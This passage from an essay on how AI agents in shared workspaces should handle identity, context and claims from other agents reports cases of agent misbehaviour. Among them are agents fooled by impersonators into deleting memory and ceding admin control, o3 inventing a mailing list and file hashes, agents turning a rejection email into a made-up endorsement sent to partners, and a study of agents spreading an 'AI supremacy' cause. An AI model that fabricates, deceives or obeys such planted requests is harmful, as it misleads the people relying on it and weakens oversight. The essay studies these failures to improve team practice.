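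Claude thus treats people and bots differently, since it sometimes answers people who haven't mentioned it. That seems right, because a person who gets no answer may lose an afternoon, whereas a monitoring bot doesn't need an answer. But the rule can keep Claude from warning another agent that has made a mistake. In the February study, Doug saw from Mira's summary of its day that Mira had moved a file for a researcher. Doug had refused the same request as suspicious, and it warned Mira without being asked. Under Claude Tag's rule, Claude would have stayed silent in Doug's place unless a person had asked about the summary or Mira had mentioned Claude.

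The rule does not limit how many exchanges can follow, so two agents that keep mentioning each other still need a cap. It also depends on a setting that teams may change for other reasons. If a channel sets Claude to reply only when mentioned, Claude no longer answers bots' mentions at the channel's top level, only people's. Claude also doesn't answer bots' mentions in channels shared with another company.

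A person who wants Claude's view of another agent's answer should paste that answer into the request. Anthropic noted in the July version of its documentation that when someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, Claude loads up to 50 messages but leaves out other bots' replies.

### Accounts and attribution

An agent can work through its own accounts or a person's. Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?*, a lesson for teams, describes a single-user agent as an extension of one person, with that person's credentials, while an agent that serves a team "operates as itself".

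In channels, Claude Tag uses service accounts, which an administrator sets up for it. It posts to Slack as the Claude app, and its pull requests list the Claude GitHub App as the author and link to the Slack thread where the work began. A reviewer can see that an agent wrote the code and find out who asked for it.

An agent that uses a person's credentials can reach only what that person can, but the records are harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth, in a shared channel, gives Claude a task that requires a document only she can open. Claude asks to use her connection, and if she agrees, the work runs with her permissions and is logged under her name. According to Anthropic, if Imran makes a request in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's access for it, so he cannot reach Ruth's documents through her task. But someone who later finds Ruth's name in the document's history may assume she made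 Claude's changes herself. Pull requests avoid this problem because Claude opens them under its own GitHub identity, even when a person requests them in a direct message.

The best label names both the agent and the person it is working for. Under Moore's 2004 email standard, for example, an out-of-office reply gives the absent person's name as the sender, and the header shows that software sent it.

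Agents may get more cooperation if they pass their messages off as a person's, which makes labelling those messages more important. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that colleagues really dislike it when someone's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the person asked. This is one executive's impression, but it suggests a sensible norm. If Ruth's agent needs a favour from Imran, Ruth should ask him herself, and her agent should not post the request as if she had written it.

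### One name, several sessions

In Anthropic's Claude Tag, the display name shows whether a reply came from Claude's general presence in the channel or from a working session. Replies from the general presence appear under the plain name "Claude". Replies from a working session add a short description of its task in square brackets, such as "Claude [debugging a failing deploy]".

Without the description, people can easily hold one instance to another's promise. Suppose Claude tells Ruth in one thread that it will not merge the login fix until she has tested it. An hour later, Imran asks for the fix in another thread, and Claude merges it. Ruth concludes that Claude broke its word, but the second session may never have seen the promise, because sessions in different threads don't share their state directly. The descriptions would show Ruth that two sessions were involved, but not which of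 them should have known. She could find that out from the full session record, which Claude links to when it posts its results.

In a similar case in February, Alex, one of six researchers whose names Ash had published, demanded that Ash delete the names from its memory. Ash removed them from its files and said that the record was gone. Then, in a separate private conversation, it acknowledged knowing Alex, because the names were still in the context of the running session. Ash accurately explained the difference between its files and the session's context, but the explanation looked evasive, and Alex used the contradiction to press for more concessions.

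After Doug's warning, Mira also promised to refuse such requests from that researcher in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so a later session might well have complied again.

People should not have to work out which instance of an agent made which promise. An agent should save any promise that extends beyond its session where later sessions will check, such as in the pull request, or say plainly that it can only speak for the current thread. If someone cites a promise from another session, the agent should look it up before it acts, because replying that it didn't make the promise doesn't help the person, even if it's true.

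### Mistaken identity

Agents can lose track of which messages are their own. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord, Flux mistook its own earlier posts for messages from a second copy of itself. It began to publish its source code to compare itself with this supposed copy. Ash correctly described the mistake but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Software can prevent this by marking or filtering out an agent's own posts.

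Impersonation caused more damage. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative control. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so it is available in every channel.

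In another case, two agents reached the right conclusion but relied on a flawed check. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message as a trick. But to check it, they asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied that he was still their creator. Both took this as proof, even though the message had said that account was compromised. One then noted that the other had caught the trick too and called this "good redundancy".

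The reply did not prove the owner's identity, because a thief in control of the account would have written the same thing. The second agent's agreement added no evidence, since both agents relied on the same account. An agent that confirms someone's identity should say how it checked. A second agent should use a different method, such as asking a colleague to phone the owner, or say that it has no separate evidence.

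### When one agent may answer for another

"Do not answer for another agent" is a good default, but people do not follow it strictly among themselves. Stivers and Robinson (2006), in *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, studied about 260 questions in recorded conversations among American families and friends and between doctors and patients. When a question was meant for a particular person, that person answered about 85% of the time. Others generally answered only after a silence or some sign of difficulty. At one family dinner, a mother asked the father, who was on the phone, what he was doing, and their son answered "He's listening" after 0.7 seconds of silence.

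Stivers and Robinson conclude that people care more about getting an answer than about who gives it. They studied questions that ask for information and deliberately left out requests for action, so their evidence doesn't justify an agent carrying out a task that someone assigned to another agent. Even for questions, it matters that the boy who answered for his father reported something he could see, rather than explaining his father's reasons or making a promise for him.

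The best exception to the default is a question whose answer is already on record. If someone asks Imran's agent whether the login tests passed, any agent can link to the test log, so readers don't have to trust either agent. The agent that shares the link should check that the log covers the current version of the code. The log can't show what Imran's agent intends to do next or why it chose a particular fix. If Ruth's agent runs on the same model as Imran's, it could write a convincing explanation, but that explanation would still be a guess.

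If an agent is offline, someone else may need to answer in its place. But a silent agent may still be working, since agents can take several minutes to post anything. Suppose someone asks Imran's agent a question. If it has reacted with an emoji, the others should wait. If it hasn't reacted within a time the team has agreed on, another agent can share what is on record and tell Imran that his agent isn't responding.

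Urgency justifies a shorter wait, but it doesn't give the second agent more knowledge or authority. People also commonly claim urgency to manipulate others. In the February study, a researcher who claimed to be running out of time got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When a matter is urgent, an agent should alert the responsible person at once and take only the steps its own principal has authorised. For example, Ruth's agent could hold back its own merge, but it should not approve one for Imran's agent.

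An agent that does answer in another's place could write something like this:

> This is Ruth's agent. Imran's agent hasn't responded since 14:05. The test log shows that the login tests passed at 13:50 on the current version (link). I don't know whether Imran's agent plans to merge it. @Imran, can you decide?

When Imran's agent comes back, it should correct the answer if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, an emoji reaction is enough to show that the agent has seen the question.

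## Why instances of the same model know different things

When Imran's agent comes back and corrects what Ruth's agent said in its place, often both answered correctly from what they had read, though people will tend to assume that one made a mistake. Two instances of a single agent also disagree in this way, which is harder to notice because both post under one name.

### Where context comes apart

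Claude Tag is a useful case because Anthropic documents what each session can read. Each thread has its own session, with its own working copy of any files. Anthropic currently describes one more session for the channel, which reads the messages outside threads and opens a thread when a task needs longer work. All of these sessions can look through the channel's history, but an old message enters an instance's context only if the instance looks it up.

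The channel's own session doesn't last long either. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude replaces it after about an hour without activity, or once it is about a day old and the channel has gone quiet. The new session can read the channel's history and memory but doesn't have what the old one was working on.

When someone first mentions Claude partway through a thread, Claude receives only some of the thread's messages. According to Anthropic, in July it received at most the first 50, so in a long thread it could miss the latest messages, which people were most likely to be asking about. The documentation no longer gives a number or specifies which messages Claude receives. Anthropic still advises people to restate anything critical in a long thread.

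Two instances can also have different information about a single message. If someone deletes a reply, a session that has already read it keeps the text and isn't notified of the deletion, while a session that starts later won't find the reply. If Ruth asks Claude to post an announcement in another channel, the replies to that announcement never reach the session she asked.

Instances can also differ in their settings, because a thread keeps the custom instructions, plugins and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) it started with. If an administrator adds an instruction on Thursday that forbids merging on Fridays, a thread that began on Wednesday won't have it. Connections to outside systems used to work the same way, but an administrator can now add one that works in threads already running. Claude doesn't announce the new connection, so an instance in an old thread may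 tell people it can't reach the payment provider's status page when it could if someone asked it to use that connection by name.

An instance's memory depends on the channel it is in. According to Anthropic, Claude keeps notes for each channel and for the whole workspace. It reads the workspace notes in every channel but can add to them only from public ones. If a team decides in a private channel to postpone a release and Claude saves the decision, an instance in a public channel won't have it. This protects confidential information, but it also means the public instance could promise a release that the team has already postponed.

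### Two correct answers

Suppose Ruth starts a thread on Tuesday at 10:02 by asking Claude whether the login fix is ready to merge. The instance in her thread checks the pull request and tells her it's ready because the tests pass and a reviewer has approved it. At 10:20 Imran replies in the thread that the merge should wait until Thursday, when the payment provider finishes its maintenance. The instance confirms that it will wait.

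At 11:15 Leila, from support, asks in the main channel whether the fix can go out today, so she can tell customers. The channel's session reads only messages outside threads, so it has not seen Imran's reply. It opens a new thread for Leila, where a second instance checks the pull request and tells her it can. At 11:30 Ruth asks the same question in her own thread, and the first instance tells her the fix can't go out today.

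| Fact | Instance in Ruth's thread | Instance in Leila's thread |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass and a reviewer has approved the fix | Has read it | Has read it |
| Imran wants to wait until Thursday | Has read it | Has not read it |
| Leila is about to tell customers | Has not read it | Has read it |

Each instance answered correctly from its own context, but neither could foresee that Leila would promise customers a fix that Imran had postponed, because foreseeing this required information from both threads.

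The second instance could have found Imran's message in the channel's history, but it had no reason to search because the pull request had passing tests and an approval. Anthropic's *Prompt library* warns that even a correction applies only to the thread where it was made unless someone has Claude save it. The August update has made threads less separate by letting Claude pass messages to work already under way. According to Anthropic, Claude can now also notice when two investigations concern the same bug. It might send Leila's question to Ruth's thread if it recognised that the two were related.

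A more dependable fix is for the first instance to record the delay on the pull request, like any other promise that later sessions need to know about.

### Common ground with a name

People expect Claude to remember in one thread what it agreed to in another, which is reasonable given how conversation normally works. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain how people build common ground through a process they call grounding. A speaker presents something, and the listener has to give some evidence of having understood it. The process continues until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks that she heard the last words correctly, he confirms them, and she answers no. Both of them treat the question as asked only at that point.

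Evidence of understanding can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a suitable next turn, like answering a question. The first instance gave Ruth and Imran such evidence when it confirmed that it would wait, so they could rightly treat the delay as common ground with that instance. The instance in Leila's thread had given them no evidence.

In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* explains that people rely on rules of thumb to decide what others already know. One obvious rule is that someone who took part in a conversation this morning still remembers it this afternoon. This works well for human colleagues but fails for Claude, because Claude has the same name and picture in every thread while its context differs from thread to thread.

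The mistake can last for several messages because a language model can answer almost anything fluently. Suppose Ruth goes to Leila's thread and asks, "Is it still on hold?" The instance there may take "it" to mean something in the pull request and give a sensible reply about the wrong thing. Clark and Brennan treat a suitable next turn as excellent evidence of understanding between people, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from an agent that can produce a plausible one without knowing the background.

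Chat also leaves a record, which can make common ground look larger than it is. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect how people establish that they understand each other, including whether they can review earlier messages. An instance may not have read every message in the channel, but a team may assume it has because the messages are available and agents read quickly. People in a chat also can't see when someone looks confused.

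People often repeat details back when they need to get them exactly right. In calls to British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. An instance that joins a piece of work can do the same with the facts it depends on. If it writes, "I'm treating this as approved, with no delay on the merge," Ruth can quickly see that this is wrong.

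### What a memory note leaves out

An agent's memory note holds less than the agent knew when writing it. According to Kozobarich, an agent in the AI Village takes 40 actions and then decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. A sentence such as "o3 thinks the list is in the shared drive, but I couldn't open it" might shrink over several rounds of summarising to "the list is in the shared drive".

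A mistaken note that records only a conclusion does more damage than no note. An agent that has forgotten a task may waste some time repeating it, but an agent with a confident note has no reason to check it. Village agents often catch such errors during a session because they can compare what they see with the log of their own actions. In the next session, the agent has only the conclusion and accepts it as true.

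A team can also adopt wrong notes as settled practice. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, written by one of the Village agents, describes a belief that only the organisation's administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes a website from a code repository. In fact, whoever created a repository could do it. After a person pointed this out, Claude Opus 4.6 immediately published the agents' 16,500-line handbook, then spent several hours correcting the mistake in 18 of its sections.

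### The contact list that never existed

The best-known case in AI Village happened in spring 2025, when four agents were organising an event for 100 people. According to *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then searched for the list for four days, two hours a day, while several people told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

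As they searched, the agents kept producing what looked like evidence that the list existed. The empty file had the right name. Their notes recorded hours of looking, and an agent whose notes say it spent yesterday looking for a list has some reason to think there is one. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a model summarised, adds that o3 reported hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a string of characters that software computes from a file's contents, so o3 must have made these up too. An organiser later told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated some lost sign-ups "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

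Kozobarich appears to describe the same incident, without naming the document, and reports that the agents took the correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed that they had searched, but not that there was anything to find. An instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later described the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". That sentence leaves out that the people were right.

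Newer models may invent fewer lists, but any agent that summarises its own notes still has to choose which doubts to keep. Doubts are easy to cut because sentences read better without them.

### Facts that only one agent has

The Village agents all had the same wrong information. Groups also fail when one member has the right information and the others never hear it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task to study this. Everyone in a group gets some shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also gets facts that nobody else has, and the group must combine these to see which option is right. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

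*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies through a tunnel, and that North Hill offers only a school without privacy and has a mudslide on its walking trails. From these shared facts, North Hill looks worst. But each agent also knows something the others don't, which sounds minor on its own. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, while people can still reach North Hill by the driveway.

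A fact that only one agent knows is less likely to come up in a group discussion, partly because no other agent can mention it. Suppose four agents each know one fact that the others don't, and each agent independently mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.5. A fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. All four unique facts come up in only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of discussions. Even if each agent mentions its unique fact 90% of the time, all four come up in only 66% of discussions.

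People also struggle to pool facts that only some of them know. *Consilience* cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unshared ones and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts. When Li and colleagues gave human groups three such tasks, 12.5% of answers were correct before discussion and 38.5% after it. Among people who had every fact from the start, 60.4% were correct.

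Language models show the same weakness, often in a stronger form. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them released in 2025, on 65 tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but by less than one point in groups of seven. *Consilience* (2026) likewise warns that more agents or more rounds of discussion do not guarantee better reasoning.

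Anthropic ran its own version in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the better option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. If four agents each voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so discussion gave most of the models little advantage over voting at random.

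Anthropic observes that when only one agent knows a fact, that agent either never mentions it, or mentions it but doesn't press it once the others agree on something else. Mythos 5 largely overcomes this problem, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will. Li and colleagues found that versions of GPT-5 did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, even though they reasoned better on their own.

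Li and colleagues then looked for the step at which groups fail, using 18 of the tasks:

| How the group of agents worked | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One more agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| A short exchange of facts came before the decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posted all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents can combine the facts once they have them, as the last row shows, but they fail to bring them up. A summary helps less because it can only repeat what somebody has already posted.

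### Norms for instances that know different things

An agent should say what it has read and name the most likely gap. In Leila's thread, the second instance could have written that the pull request was ready but that it hadn't read the other threads about it. Leila would then have known to ask Ruth. The experiments suggest that such a warning only partly helps. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy on three of the tasks from 23% to 37%. A warning is also less useful if it appears in every message, so the agent should name a specific gap that could change the answer.

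An agent should also link to its source. This norm would probably have ended the search for the contact list on the first day, because o3 had nothing to link to. But once Sonnet had made the empty file, a link to it would have looked convincing in the chat, so an agent should open whatever it links to and say what it found there.

An agent should keep the date, the source and any doubt next to each claim in its memory. The note about the payment provider at the start could have read: "Provider may have shortened its timeout. Guess from error logs, 3 November, no notice found." A single date at the top of the file is not enough, because it shows when the agent rewrote the file, not when it last checked each fact. For example, the memory file reproduced in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* opens with the date and time of its last consolidation, 4 December 2026.

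These details take up space, and Anthropic advises keeping entries short because long ones crowd out everything else. The date and source are more worth including than most details because they help a later session decide whether to check the claim or delete it. Anthropic also recommends reviewing memory regularly, such as weekly, to remove entries about repositories, owners or conventions that no longer exist. No experiment here has compared dated, hedged notes with plain ones, so the case for them rests on observations of the Village.

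The best-tested norm is to volunteer facts that others may lack, and its wording matters. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on the three tasks to 47%, far below their accuracy when the software posted every fact for them. The agents in the experiments each had at most about a dozen facts, but an agent at work may have read hundreds of pages. It can't post everything it has read, and it doesn't know which facts are new to the others.

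The short exchange is more practical. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this on three models without telling the agents that their information differed, and it brought accuracy to between 73% and 80%. A team could use the exchange before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a release, and skip it for others.

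Finally, an instance should find out what another instance had read before contradicting it, for example when Leila quotes the first instance's "no" and the second would say "yes". In Claude Tag, the second instance can look through earlier sessions in the channel and read their transcripts, but it cannot search their full text, so it helps if the person asking gives a topic or a time. Anthropic says that separate sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, can message each other directly.

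An agent that asks another about a disagreement should not give way just to be agreeable. In a hidden-profile task, the agent that disagrees may be the only one with the decisive fact, and the group fails if that agent drops the point. Assigning an agent to disagree is not a reliable substitute for real disagreement. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second instance would do better to ask, "What have you read that I haven't?" Whichever instance learns something new should then correct its answer in the thread where it originally answered, because Leila may never open Ruth's thread.

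### Working in the open

None of these norms helps when no instance has access to a fact. If Imran had asked for the delay in a private message to Ruth, neither instance could have found the request. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) therefore advises teams to work in public within the company, keep new channels open by default, and write down every decision where agents can search for it. An agent that can read the decisions from a team's meetings, for example, won't propose a project the team has dropped. Anthropic sets a few security boundaries around whole workspaces, so people and agents don't have to decide who may see each new document.

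Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, gives similar advice in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*: keep channels public unless there is a specific reason to close one, because agents reporting on a subject can't see what is said about it in private channels. Both companies sell products that work better when customers give them access to more text, and neither gives measurements. The hidden-profile results still support the principle, since agents did very well when they had every fact.

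But an instance can miss information that is openly available, as the second instance missed Imran's request in a public channel. DeLanghe recalls that Slack's early research found that conversation did not turn into knowledge and that people still had to repeat themselves. She expects agents to change this. The Village gives some reason to doubt that they will, because its agents write onboarding guides and lists of lessons but rarely go back to them, even though they can now search the Village's history.

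Working in the open also reduces people's privacy. Claude's transcripts include messages from everyone in a conversation, including guests, and according to Anthropic, deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it. If a public channel becomes private, any workspace notes that Claude saved from it stay readable across the workspace until an owner of the organisation deletes them. DeLanghe thinks that once a company has restricted access to its sensitive material, people use private messages mostly because they dislike others seeing their half-finished work. She suggests that colleagues should receive rough drafts in good faith. That may reassure people about their colleagues, but a copy of their messages would still be stored.

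Messages also take time to read, and DeLanghe herself warns that more of them can keep people from finding what they need. One engineering leader at Anthropic taught his agents to collect their questions into one batch, repeat the key context and limit how many items each person sees at once. Agents can also have too much to read. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, a guide for developers, describes agents that share the same files but each have their own conversation history, because isolated contexts help improve their output.

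Teams can get most of the benefit by sharing their decisions, even if the discussion behind them stays private. Ruth and Imran can keep their argument about the maintenance and their rough drafts to themselves. Once they agree, one of them should post the outcome on the pull request: "Do not merge before Thursday, provider maintenance, Imran, 11 November." Leila's instance would find that line even if it had read none of the discussion.

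## Believing and repeating what another agent says

The line on the pull request names Imran, so any agent that finds it knows whose decision it is. Suppose Imran's agent had instead posted "Don't merge before Thursday" in the channel, without giving a name or a reason. Ruth's agent could treat that message as an instruction or as information about what Imran's agent wants.

### What authority the message has

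Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, including whose instructions count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly gives factors for Claude to weigh, along with some things it should never do. It names three kinds of principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. If Ruth's agent runs on Claude, Imran's agent is normally none of these, so its messages have no authority of their own, although they may be good evidence of what Imran wants. A coordinator that hands out tasks does have authority, because it acts as the user for the agents it directs.

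OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override root rules, which OpenAI sets, while guidelines are defaults that are easy to override. The order has no level for a colleague's agent. An earlier version of the Spec said models should, by default, treat instructions inside quoted text, files and tool outputs as information rather than commands, and another agent's message usually arrives in one of those forms.

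OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

An exception applies when the user has, in effect, given another agent's output some authority. Since October 2025, OpenAI has let models treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. If Ruth asks her agent to carry out the release plan that Imran's agent wrote, she has authorized the plan's ordinary steps, but not a step that deletes last year's customer records, unless she knew it was there.

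Relayed approvals need more care than requests. If Imran's agent writes "Ruth has approved the merge", Ruth's agent should treat that as a claim and check the pull request or ask her. Otherwise any agent could get a merge through by claiming that someone had approved it. Agents also shouldn't use delegation to get around a prohibition, and Mowshowitz notes a new line in the Spec against this. For example, if Ruth's agent may not open the salary file, it may not ask Imran's agent to read it out.

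### Finding out who lies

Most messages between agents contain claims but no requests. An agent that treats these claims as information still has to decide whether they are true.

Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. The agent relied on four scripted scouts, who reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

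The listener can detect lies because some scouts have seen the same roads. Suppose the bridge takes 50 minutes. Scout A reports 20 minutes, and scout B reports 50. One of them must be wrong, but the listener can't tell which. Then scout C, who has also seen the bridge, reports 50. Now A is the likely liar, and the listener can also discount A's reports about roads that no other scout has seen.

The researchers compared the models with two simple policies. The first averages all the reports, no matter who sent them. In the example, it would estimate 40 minutes for the bridge and wrongly choose it over the tunnel. The second drops a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it, and so would choose the tunnel.

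Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Guessing between two routes would score about 0.5, so the Sonnet models were getting little use out of the honest scouts' reports.

False reports are harder to detect in a workplace in some respects. Unlike the scripted scout, a clever liar would tell the truth about anything a colleague can check and lie about the rest. Agents at work also often divide up the reading to avoid duplication, which leaves no overlapping reports to compare. Before a release, it would be worth having two agents read the error logs separately.

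### Why general distrust is no cure

Telling every agent to be more suspicious might reduce gullibility, but it would worsen hidden-profile failures, in which one agent has the decisive fact and the others don't act on it. Anthropic points out that the two problems need opposite corrections, because a listener who relies on a bad source needs more doubt and a group that ignores its one well-informed member needs less.

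An agent that disagrees with all the others may be lying, or it may be the only one that is right. To judge which, the others should consider whether anyone else has checked the evidence. If two agents have read the test log and a third describes it differently, the third is probably wrong. But if only one agent has read the payment provider's notice, the others' disagreement counts for little, and they should read the notice themselves.

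Human institutions have procedures for making similar distinctions, but AI agents have few. One of Anthropic's examples is courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness.

Without such checks, agents can act on unfounded suspicion, as happened in AI Village. Kozobarich describes a game there in which the agents built software together and each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the code. DeepSeek's agent read the irregular indentation in GPT-5's code as a secret message made of the letters E and G. The code contained no secret message or reference to an egg, but the agents voted GPT-5 out.

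The agents also voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A later session that loads this note will start out distrusting an agent that told the truth.

### A denial and an endorsement

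The same game produced the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update in the public chat that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet answered that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

The explanation may have been convincing because memory and chat are different, but the message was in the chat. Some agents looked for it and couldn't find it. Opus 4.5, which had been right from the start, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich reports that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

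Sonnet may have been lying, as the game encouraged, or it may no longer have had the message in its context. The others didn't need to know which, because a log that the software writes is better evidence of what an agent posted than the agent's own account, however confident. The agents who couldn't find the message should have reported where they had searched, since a failed search in the wrong place doesn't show whether the message exists. Opus 4.5 should have reopened the log before it apologised.

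In the other case, the false claim was flattering, and no agent had a reason to dispute it. During a project on global poverty, the Village agents built a website that helps people check which benefits they can get, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents reinterpreted the rejection as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and one or more of them saved this claim in memory to include in all future outreach.

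As the agents repeated the claim, they added details that had no basis in the email. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective partners that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, that it had cut manual screening time by 90%, and that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

The agents could have invented the endorsement gradually, each believing it was passing on an established fact with slightly better wording. If the memory note had linked to Heifer's email, the next agent to open the link would have found a refusal. This was also worse than a mistake that stayed inside the team, because the people who received these messages couldn't look at the agents' files.

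The sabotage game gave the agents a reason to deceive, but Kozobarich's examples do fit an experiment she cites on the "Mandela effect". Agents in a group discussion heard others support false claims about checkable facts with persuasive but bad evidence, and many of these claims later appeared in the agents' memories.

### Carrying the source and counting it once

An agent that repeats a claim should therefore include its source and any doubt about it, just as it should when saving the claim to memory. If Ruth's agent passes on the timeout claim from Imran's agent's note, the next agent to repeat it should link to the note, not to Ruth's agent's message. Otherwise each repetition adds another link to follow, and readers give up on tracing the claim.

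Knowing the source also lets readers count the evidence properly. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks, and each agent that checks it gets the right answer 80% of the time. If three agents check separately and all call it true, the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If one agent checks and two repeat its answer, the channel still shows three agreeing messages, but the chance is only 80%.

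Separate checks of a log by instances of the same model are worth something, but the instances may all misread it in the same way. A check by a person, a different model or a test that runs the code would add more. Agents are prone to overlook shared sources of error. In the February study, two agents relied on the same possibly stolen account and counted their agreement as a safeguard. Kozobarich sees the same problem across the Village, where agreement among several agents starts to feel like evidence.

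Following this norm has to take little effort, though. When the Village agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they sensibly sent donors to official donation links so that nobody had to trust an AI agent. But they then put more effort into building and promoting their verification procedures than into reaching donors, partly because their rules limited whom they could contact. For most claims, a link and a few words on what the agent checked are enough. An agent should check the original again if a claim will be shared outside the company or used to justify something hard to undo.

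### Ideas that ask to be passed on

The Heifer claim spread because it was useful to the agents, but some messages spread because they contain a request to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread among six agents working on a shared coding project. The researchers instructed one agent to promote a cause, either fairly harmless, such as whale welfare, or harmful, such as AI supremacy over people. That agent could only send direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end of the run.

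The harmless causes spread more readily than the harmful ones. AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A cause that took hold could displace the agents' work. In one run, agents on Haiku 4.5 began discussing whale song and started a project to preserve it. Agents with no task of their own were more likely to adopt a cause. When the first agent could reach the team only through a single intermediary, the cause usually did not reach the rest of the team.

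Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present. They refined the first agent's instructions over many rounds to make the cause spread, so their results show that it can spread, not how often it would do so by accident. The most useful finding for a team is that a brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

That is a better result than warnings produced in the hidden-profile experiments, perhaps because refusing a suspicious request is easier than working out what one's colleagues haven't read. A team can require its agents to pass a message on only because the task needs it, never because it contains an instruction to do so. It can also require them not to save another agent's instructions to memory unless their own principal agrees.

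### When a true claim should stay where it is

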